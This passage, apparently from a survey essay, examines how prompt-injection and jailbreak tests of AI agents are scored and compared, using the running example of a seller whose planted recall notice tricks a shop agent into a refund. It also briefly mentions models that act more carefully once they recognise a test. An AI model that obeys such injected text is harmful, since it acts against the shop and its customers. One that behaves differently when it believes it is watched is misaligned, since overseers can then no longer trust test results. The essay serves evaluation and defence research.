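| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge | Restricted documents: 3 | Restricted documents: 3 |
| Opportunity | Moderate: 4 | Moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 21 | 16 |

A total of 20 to 24 means that the attack requires an attacker of high potential, and 14 to 19 means moderate. If this is the easiest attack on the terminal, laboratory A will conclude that the terminal resists attackers of moderate potential, and laboratory B will conclude that it doesn't. The laboratories disagree only about how skilled and patient the attacker has to be, not about what the attack does.

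Certification bodies try to prevent such disagreements by setting detailed rules for each kind of product. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024) draws on the experience of evaluators and industry and includes worked examples for removing a chip's packaging. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA (2025), has published a similar document for hardware with security boxes, and evaluators must follow it under the EU's certification scheme.

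The scoring rules are detailed, but public evidence that laboratories score consistently is limited. A direct test would have several laboratories rate the same attacks independently and publish how much their scores differ. Without such a test, the rules suggest that certifiers take the problem seriously but don't show that they have solved it. The vendor also usually chooses and pays the laboratory, which gives the laboratory a reason to resolve doubtful cases in the product's favour.

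The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* separates the effort of working out an attack from the effort of repeating it, for example once somebody has published a script. The general method dropped this distinction in version 3.1, but the document keeps it because users of certified products need it to judge their risk. The distinction would be very useful for agents too, because attacks on them can follow the same pattern, with most of the effort going into training the attack model.

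The point values would transfer badly to prompt injection. The kettle seller needs less than a day (0 points), no special skill (0), public information (0), easy access (1) and an ordinary computer (0), which totals 1. Software that rewrites the notice three hundred times in an afternoon would score little more. Most prompt injections would probably fall in the lowest band, which covers everything below 10, so the scale would hardly distinguish a careless seller from a determined one.

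### The same attacks, different conclusions

MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations test endpoint detection and response software, which watches computers for signs of an intruder. MITRE picks a real criminal or state-backed group, reconstructs its typical attack, and runs the same steps against every vendor's product. Each step corresponds to a technique in the ATT&CK catalogue. MITRE publishes what each product recorded at each step, but it offers little interpretation and does not name a winner.

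Vendors fill that gap. Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation*, compared their claims with the published data. In the 2020 round, CrowdStrike claimed 100% detection across all 20 steps of the attack. The 20 steps contained 174 smaller ones, and the result depends heavily on what counts as a detection:

| What counts as a detection | CrowdStrike's result |
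|---|---|
| The vendor's count of the 20 main steps | 20 of 20 (100%) |
| The product recorded the substep | 152 of 174 (87%) |
| The product also raised an alarm | 64 of 174 (37%) |

Shen and colleagues say that the claim doesn't match the results and that other vendors made similar claims. The claim could still be literally true if a main step counts as detected whenever the product records any part of it. Alarms matter more than records to a buyer who wants to be warned about intruders, although alarms at every substep could easily overwhelm the buyer's staff.

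Independent analysts also have to make choices that affect the ranking. Shen and colleagues propose a confidence score that gives 4 points when a product identifies the exact technique, 3 when it identifies the intruder's aim, 2 for a general alarm and 1 for only a record. They divide the total by the maximum possible for the substeps the product picked up. A product that identifies the technique in half of these substeps and only records the rest scores 62.5%, while one that raises a general alarm every time scores 50%. If a general alarm were worth 3 points, the second product would score 75% and rank first. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the weights intuitively.

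Comparing years is even harder, because MITRE changed its categories and how it counted detections. Shen and colleagues report that the share of substeps visible to AhnLab's product rose from 51.7% in 2020 to 76.1% in 2022, and they take this and similar gains as a sign that the industry has improved. The industry may have improved, but the 2022 round also imitated different groups and used 109 substeps instead of 174, so the attack could have been easier to see.

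Vendors can also adjust their products during the test. MITRE marks detections that arrived late or appeared only after a configuration change, but counts them like any others in its headline totals. Shen and colleagues therefore calculate the share of visible substeps without either mark. A buyer who installs the product with its normal settings needs that figure too.

### What agent testers can borrow

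Agent tests share some features with each scheme but lack the combination that made the image rankings work:

| | Image classifiers | Common Criteria | ATT&CK Evaluations | Agent tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the attacker | Exact: ε | Points that experts assign | Fixed list of steps | Exact for write access and attempts, but not for how persuasive a text is |
| Strong common attack | AutoAttack, for classifiers without randomness | None: evaluators look for their own | The same steps for every product | None that works well across agents |
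| Success test | Wrong label | Breach of the product's stated security goals | Agreed categories, but no agreed score | Program for some goals, judge model for others |
| Pressure to optimise | Defences can resist AutoAttack and fail against other attacks | Vendor usually pays the laboratory | Vendors choose the most flattering count | Developers can train models on known attacks |

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that research on language models has become less rigorous than the work on images. They accept that a prompt injection often has a clear goal, such as sending an unauthorised email, and that a program can then measure success. Their main complaint is that the attacker may write anything, so there is no equivalent of ε, the limit on how much an attacker may change an image.

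Testers could set an artificial limit, such as 200 characters for the kettle seller. A program could check the length exactly, and a seller with 400 characters could do everything that one with 200 can, just as a larger ε allows every change that a smaller one does. But two texts of the same length can differ greatly in how well they work as attacks. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) notes that researchers still have no agreed definition of how hard a language model is to attack. The norm has a milder form of this weakness, since pictures at the same distance from the original can look very different. A limit can therefore make tests comparable even if it measures difficulty imperfectly, as long as everyone uses an attack strong enough to exploit what the limit allows.

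For agents, a strong shared attack is probably harder to develop than a shared limit on the attacker. Rando and colleagues wrote that people still found better attacks on language models than automated methods did. Automated attackers have improved a great deal since then, but most groups keep their best ones private. RobustBench's rule against randomness would exclude any agent that samples its actions. An equivalent of AutoAttack for agents would have to repeat each scenario many times, and its makers would have to update it as developers trained models to resist it.

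RobustBench's column for the best known attack would be easier to copy. An agent leaderboard could show the result of a standard attack beside the highest attack success rate anyone had achieved under the same threat model. Readers could then see when a defence that resisted the standard attack had been broken by another one. This requires the tested system to remain available. RobustBench keeps copies of many of its classifiers for anyone to download, but companies often update their language models without announcing it, so a later attack may be tested on a different model from the one on the leaderboard.

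## Do explicit threat models make results comparable?

Suppose two laboratories use the same threat-model file to test different versions of the shop's agent against the kettle seller, and the first measures an attack success rate (ASR) of 30% and the second 10%. The second version may be safer, but the second laboratory may instead have used a weaker attack, or a judge model that missed some of the refunds. The shared file does rule out some other explanations, such as the seller having had more attempts in the first test.

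### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, compare ASRs with survival rates in medical trials. A trial measures survival among the patients who took part, and doctors use the figure to estimate survival among everyone who might take the drug. In the same way, testers measure how often the attacks they ran succeeded, and readers use the ASR to estimate the probability of success, α, in a much larger population of possible attacks. A threat model M defines that population:

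M = (s, D, C)

- The success criteria s give 1 for a response that counts as a success and 0 for any other.
- The goal distribution D says which harmful goals attackers pursue and how often.
- The conditions C cover the attacker's constraints, resources and information, among other things.

The criteria s are an ideal, such as the verdict of an expert who knows the shop's policy perfectly. Testers have only a judge J that approximates s and a finite list of test cases that approximates D. They also have to decide how to combine several attempts at the same goal into one result, and that choice changes what α means.

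A comparison of two ASRs is meaningful if the two values of α are worth comparing and each ASR measures its own α accurately. Chouldechova and colleagues call the first condition conceptual coherence and the second measurement validity.

C is the least formal part of this definition, an open list in ordinary words, while s is a function and D is a probability distribution. This does little harm in the paper's examples, which are all jailbreaks of chat models, because the attacker nearly always has the same access, through a typed prompt. Attackers of agents differ far more, and C would have to include their access, knowledge and budget. A threat-model file like the shop's is one way to write C down precisely. The chat models are also very old, mostly versions of Llama 2, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on the model.

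### Best of 392 against a single try

In one of these examples, a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 0.89 for its own method and 0.31 for an established one, GCG. The new method sent each harmful request unaltered, sampled eight responses under each of 49 settings, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising of the 392 for the judge. GCG ran 500 steps to improve a string of characters added to the request, but then sampled only one response.

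If a request has a 1% chance of success per response, 392 independent responses will include at least one success 98% of the time. The 0.89 and the 0.31 therefore estimate different quantities, and their difference doesn't show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison, in which GCG would also count as successful if any of 392 strings from its 500 steps worked.

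They also checked whether some sampling settings really make a model more vulnerable, by collecting 49 responses to each request under every setting. The average success rate for a single response stayed near 0.2, except at the highest temperatures (the most random settings). The best-of-49 rate, which counts a request as a success if any of its 49 responses succeeds, began rising at much lower temperatures. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it slightly above zero for others, and with 49 tries, even a small chance often produces at least one success.

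Another study had given 17 jailbreak methods about 50 tries each and compared them with unaltered requests that got one try. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the unaltered requests 50 tries as well, their attack success rate against Llama 2 7B was 0.83. The best of the 17 methods had scored 0.88, and most of the others had scored below 0.6.

The 0.83 may be too high because it was measured at a temperature of 2.0, where models often write nonsense that a judge may mistake for compliance. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) report this happening at an ordinary temperature of 0.8. They sent Llama 2 7B each of 50 unaltered harmful requests 100 times. A check for refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as successful attacks, partly because incoherent responses contain no refusal. A judge model that looked for specific, convincing answers counted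 25 (50%), and one researcher's informal reading put the figure at about 42%.

Even so, an attack that gets 50 tries should be compared with a baseline that also gets 50. For the kettle seller, the baseline is to post one crude notice and run as many customer conversations as the sophisticated attack gets.

### How a judge can make equal systems look different

Suppose two laboratories now use the same attack and the same number of attempts. Their judge can still favour one system. Let TPR be the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. With one attempt per goal, the expected ASR is

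E(ASR) = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems on which attacks succeed exactly half the time. The judge is right about 80% of the responses from each, but the expected ASRs are 0.46 and 0.60. The error rates behind these figures follow from the formula. When α is 0.5, an accuracy of 0.8 means that TPR − FPR = 0.6. An expected ASR of 0.46 means that TPR + FPR = 0.92, and one of 0.60 means that the sum is 1.20:

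| | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.80 | 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.46 |
| System B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.80 | 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.60 |

A laboratory that reported only the judge's overall accuracy would give readers no way to notice the problem. If it measured both error rates separately for each system, anyone could undo the bias:

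α = (E(ASR) − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives 0.30/0.60 = 0.5 for both systems.

False positives matter most when attacks rarely succeed, as is now common with the strongest models. If the true rate is 2% and the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, the expected measured ASR is 0.018 + 0.049 = 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. Repeated attempts make this worse. A judge that marks 1% of failed attempts as successes, independently each time, would report a success in 63% of scenarios after 100 attempts at each, even if every attempt failed.

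Changing the judge has reversed how models rank. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge gave an ASR of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36% for the same attack. Both of the study's judges also often misclassified Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses as harmful, which rarely happened with other models.

A program that compares payment records before and after a conversation also makes mistakes, but they are much less likely to depend on how a particular model phrases its replies. This is a strong reason to prefer such a program when comparing models, wherever the attacker's goal allows it.

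### What the test cases and criteria really count

Even a perfect judge can't make results comparable if the test cases are poor. The study of 17 jailbreak methods used 160 requests that supposedly broke AI companies' usage policies. Even single, unaltered requests "succeeded" 31% to 52% of the time, depending on the model. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten requests about political activities and found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case and clearly wouldn't in two. The other seven were borderline, often because they asked whether the model could do something forbidden instead of asking it to do it.

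Agent tests can go wrong in the same way. If the user in a test scenario has told the agent to follow any instructions in the listing, the agent's compliance isn't necessarily a security failure.

An attack success rate (ASR) can also combine several conditions. In the public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action, and often its reply to the user also had to meet further conditions, such as not mentioning the injection. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 16% of attempts produced the action and about 53% of those met the other conditions, giving the published ASR of 8.5%. Counting only the action would have almost doubled the ASR. It could also have changed how the models ranked. The more robust models took the harmful action in only 1% to 3% of attempts, but the share of those actions that met the other conditions ranged from 24%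 to 46%, with no consistent pattern across model families.

### What 22 studies of attacks on agents measured

The September 2026 review by Baek and colleagues covers 11 benchmarks and 22 studies that attacked agents and published at least some of their materials. The studies used "attack success rate" for several of the outcome levels the review distinguishes, from a change in the agent's response to a change in an outside system.

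Two of the studies, AiTM and MAMA, compared ways of connecting several agents, including a chain in which each agent passes messages to the next. In AiTM, the attacker intercepted messages between agents, and chains were particularly vulnerable. In MAMA, one agent tried to extract invented personal details from another, and chains were among the safer arrangements. Both results can be right because the studies differ in what the attacker controls, how the agents communicate and what counts as harm. A company that read only that chains are "vulnerable" or "safe" could easily choose the wrong design.

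The review codes the attacker's knowledge as black-box in 13 studies, white-box in five and grey-box in three, and one study uses both black-box and grey-box attackers. The 13 black-box studies differ in what the attacker can do. They include AgentDojo, where the attacker can fill in fields of stored data, and AiTM, where it can rewrite messages between agents.

Only seven of the 22 studies tested a defence. Baek and colleagues count any such test, however weak the attacker, so fewer than seven studies may have tested an attacker that adapted to the defence. The sample probably also makes the field look better than it is, because it leaves out studies that published no materials. Ten of the 11 benchmarks come from the same 22 studies, so the benchmarks aren't independent evidence about how researchers work.

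### Nine dimensions of an injection

Even benchmarks that define success in the same way may test different kinds of attack. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, describe each prompt injection by nine properties with two values each, chosen because each one affects which defences can work:

| Property | First value | Second value | False recall notice |
|---|---|---|---|
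| Source | Untrusted | Trusted | Depends on the shop's policy |
| Fragmentation | One text | Several texts | One text |
| Visibility | Visible to the user | Hidden | Visible |
| Readability | Plain | Needs decoding or translation | Plain |
| Condition | Always applies | Applies only if something happens | Always applies |
| Agent's stored state | Unchanged | Changed for later tasks | Unchanged |
| Topic | Unrelated to the user's task | Related | Debatable |
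| Intended effect | Adds or changes actions | Changes only content | Adds a refund |
| User's task | Disrupted | Completed | Completed |

The topic is debatable because the notice concerns a kettle that the customer asked about, but she didn't ask for a refund.

Chang and colleagues classified the attacks in nine benchmarks and found that most are visible, plain, unconditional attacks that are contained in a single text and don't alter the agent's memory. A benchmark's size is a poor measure of its variety. LLMail-Inject, for example, contains 208,095 different attack texts but only four basic scenarios.

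The nine properties form 36 pairs, and each pair can take four combinations of values, which makes 144 combinations. The nine benchmarks together cover 125 of them. Of the 19 they miss, 15 are among the 36 combinations in which both properties take the value listed under "Second value". A defence could therefore do well on all nine benchmarks without being tested against certain kinds of attack.

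The classification would be a useful addition to a threat-model file because it describes the attack in detail. But it leaves out the attacker's knowledge, feedback and number of attempts. Two tests could match on all nine properties even if one allows the attacker a single attempt and the other allows three hundred.

### How much a clean result can establish

Suppose two tests do match in every respect, and no attack succeeds in either. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much such a result should change anyone's mind. Let pᵤ be the success rate that would make a system unsafe and pₛ a lower rate that would be acceptable. After n independent trials without a success, the odds that the system is unsafe should be multiplied by

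Λ₀ = [(1 − pᵤ) / (1 − pₛ)]ⁿ

When Λ₀ is near 1, the result provides almost no evidence. With n = 520, the size of a widely used set of harmful requests, rates of 1% and 0.5% give a Λ₀ of about 0.07, so a clean result reduces even odds to roughly 1 to 14. Rates of 0.1% and 0.05% give a Λ₀ of 0.77, so the same result barely changes the odds. At these lower rates, reducing the odds tenfold would take 4,602 clean trials.

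Comparing two systems takes more data than assessing one. Kaur calculates that if one system has a success rate of 1% and another has a rate of 0.5%, a test needs about 3,679 trials per system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. AgentDojo's first version has only 629 cases.

Those 629 cases aren't independent either, because they reuse 97 user tasks. The usual correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of cases in a group and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are. AgentDojo has about 6.5 cases per user task. If ρ were only 0.1, its 629 cases would give about as much information as 406 independent ones, and reusing the same attacker goals would reduce that further.

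When an attacker adapts, the whole campaign counts as one independent trial. An attacker who rewrites a notice three hundred times, learning from every failure, has completed one trial. The Google researchers' swarm of agents could send up to 320 queries in each of 100 scenarios, so it ran at most 100 independent trials rather than 32,000.

Kaur also replaces pᵤ and pₛ with q₁ and q₀, the probabilities that a particular attack procedure succeeds against an unsafe system and against an acceptable one. With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, a single failed campaign divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine. If q₀ is instead 0.85, five failed campaigns divide those odds by only 7.6. These illustrative numbers show that a high success rate doesn't by itself make an attack a good test. An attack that succeeds against nearly every system, or against none, doesn't help distinguish unsafe systems from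 acceptable ones.

To estimate q₁, testers need a positive control, a system they know is vulnerable. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a system that everyone agrees is acceptable. The formula also assumes that the system behaves the same in testing as in use. If a model recognises a test and becomes more careful, a clean result is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

### What a shared specification settles

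A shared threat-model file fixes much of C and usually part of s and D. If two laboratories use the same file, and a conformance check shows that both kept to it, they have tested the same goal with the same access and the same maximum number of attempts. Nobody could then accidentally compare a result from 392 attempts with a result from one. Published results would also stay useful for longer, because a later laboratory could repeat the test on a new model.

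When the files differ, readers can see the difference but can't correct for it. If one seller had ten attempts and the other a hundred, readers know not to compare the ASRs directly, but they can't convert one into the other because the effect of more attempts varies between scenarios. At best, they can sometimes rank the attackers by their powers, but the stronger seller's measured ASR may still be lower if the testers did a worse job of finding its best attack.

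Attack strength is the largest factor that a shared file leaves unspecified. The file can allow ten adaptive attempts and name the attacking model, but the attacker's instructions, search method and earlier practice all affect what those attempts achieve. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025), which ranks models by how well they resist attacks in ten scenarios, found that the choice of high-quality attacks affected the ranking more than edits to the scenarios did. Naming the exact attack program would remove this freedom, but the result would then apply to that program rather than to sellers in general.

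The file also can't guarantee that the judge is equally accurate on both systems or that there are enough independent trials. Testers can measure the judge's accuracy on each system, count the independent trials, and publish these figures beside the ASR. The attacker's realism is harder to measure. If two laboratories test against the same unrealistic attacker, their results will be comparable but of little use to the shop.

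### Reruns that change one thing

The clearest evidence that these details matter comes from experiments that change one part of a test and repeat it. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight jailbreak methods on three small chat models with the same 50 requests. One method translated the requests into languages with little training data. It ranked first of the eight when success was measured by checking for refusal phrases, with an attack success rate of 96.0%, and last when a judge model scored the responses, with 2.7%. In 31 of the 50 responses they reviewed, the model had only translated the request back.

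Changing the budget reversed another ranking. A method that repeatedly rewrites the request scored 64% with up to 25 responses, while one that hides it in a science-fiction story scored 32% with a single response. With at most five responses each, the rewriting method fell to 16% and the story method rose to 66%. The change also cut the rewriting method from five starting points to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. Nguyen and colleagues didn't repeat the complete experiment to measure how much the results vary by chance.

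Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, held the attacks and the language models fixed and changed the software around the models. Three attacks, five models and three agent programs, with 20 runs of each combination, gave 900 runs. Attacks that arrived in messages from another agent had these results:

| Agent program | Model saw through the attack and refused | Attack succeeded |
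|---|---|---|
| hermes | 69% | 12% |
| openclaw | 35% | 24% |
| Claude Code | 46% | 45% |

The programs present such messages to the model differently. Hermes adds a warning that the sender is untrusted, openclaw notes only that the message came from another agent, and Claude Code, which Han had to adapt to receive these messages, adds nothing. A result for "the model" would therefore be misleading unless the specification also named the program and its version. Models refused least often inside openclaw, but fewer attacks succeeded there than in Claude Code because more attacks in openclaw failed at a later stage. Runs with the same program aren't fully independent, but the differences between programs are far too large for chance to be a likely explanation.

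*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) offers some encouraging evidence about reproducibility. Its automated system turned 30 published jailbreaks into working programs and tested each against one model from the original paper. The new attack success rate was higher than the published one for 16 attacks and lower for 14, and only two fell short by more than ten points. But each of those papers described the attack itself. Results could vary much more with a threat-model file, which describes an attacker and leaves testers to invent the attack.

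No published study appears to have tested this directly by giving independent teams the same threat model for an agent and comparing what they build and measure. A simple experiment would give several teams the kettle seller's file and several others a one-paragraph description, and have all of them test the same frozen version of the agent. If ASRs varied less among the teams with the file, that would be good evidence that explicit threat models make results more comparable. Until then, the argument for explicit threat models rests on knowing which differences they remove, not on measuring how much closer the results become.

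### When benchmarks rank the same models differently

Safety benchmarks rank the same models differently, a sign that they measure different things. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, tested 12 models on four benchmarks and found almost no agreement between the safety rankings. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.10.

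The result deserves some suspicion. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 have an attack success rate of 100% on AgentDojo, which is very hard to believe. When Jain and colleagues attacked the same two models in a different set of scenarios, no first attempt succeeded. Li and colleagues calculate the AgentDojo rate as one minus a score called "security". If that score already counted successful attacks, the subtraction would have reversed the ranking. Their strongest reported correlation, −0.53 between AgentDojo and a benchmark of rule-breaking under pressure, would then become +0.53, and the benchmarks would agree considerably more. On another of the four benchmarks, 10 of the 12 models scored exactly zero, so it could hardly rank them.

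But disagreement isn't always a fault. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) also finds that three benchmarks rank the same 18 models differently. One tests whether a model recognises unsafe behaviour in a transcript, another plants instructions in tool results, and the third has a user request something harmful. According to the paper, these rankings need not match, and it concludes only that one score can't replace the others. Explicit threat models would make this obvious, because they would show that the attacker is the user in one benchmark and a third party in another.

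### The case against a standard attacker

A single test covers very little, which is the strongest reason not to agree on one standard attacker for all agent tests, even if shared specifications make results easier to compare. Chang and colleagues took 40 cases from AgentDojo's office workspace, on which GPT-5.6-Luna had an ASR of 0% and completed every user task. A language model then rewrote each case so that the injection stayed on the user's topic, depended on a condition and changed only the content of an action. Seven of the 40 new attacks succeeded.

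The original cases also couldn't distinguish between defences, because no attack succeeded against any of them. On the new cases, one attack succeeded against CaMeL, three against a detector called PromptArmor, and eight against MELON, which compares the agent's behaviour with and without the user's task. PromptArmor let the agent complete 90% of its tasks and CaMeL only 27.5%. With 40 cases, the small differences in attack success rate mean little, but the original test would have shown none of these trade-offs.

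Developers also tune their systems to any test that becomes important, deliberately or not. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) compared 15 detectors of prompt injection, each set to raise a false alarm on 1% of harmless texts. One detector, Prismor, caught 72.2% of injections on AgentDojo but 15.2% on τ-bench, while another, Sheltron, caught 20.1% on AgentDojo and 95.2% on τ-bench. Across all 15, a detector's rank on one benchmark poorly predicted its rank on another. This doesn't prove tuning, since some detectors may suit certain kinds of text, but a buyer who looked at only one of these benchmarks could choose a detector that misses most injections on the other.

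Repeating an identical procedure can make a comparison less valid. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a developer who unknowingly includes a benchmark in a model's training data. The next version scores better on the same test, but the test no longer measures what it did before. Evaluators may also need different procedures to measure the same thing. To compare how often a system produces toxic speech in English and in French, they need one definition of toxic speech but a separate set of tests for each language.

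A fixed list of attacks also leaves out any that its writers didn't think of. Testers who search freely find new kinds of attack, which is often more useful to the shop than a precise ASR for an old one. For example, a tester who discovers that the agent obeys text in product photos has found a real weakness, even if nobody knows how often the attack works. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this and apply their requirements only to tests whose results people want to compare.

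Much of this conflict disappears if the standard fixes what the attacker can do instead of the text of the attacks. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, every participant in a given scenario had the same goal and could write in the same place, but chose what to write. The organisers could therefore compare models under one threat model while hundreds of people looked for attacks that nobody had listed.

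Comparing one round of such a competition with the next is harder. If the ASR rises from one year to the next, the new models may be weaker or the new participants may be better. The organisers could distinguish these explanations by including the same older model in every round. If attacks on that unchanged model also succeed more often, the participants have probably improved.
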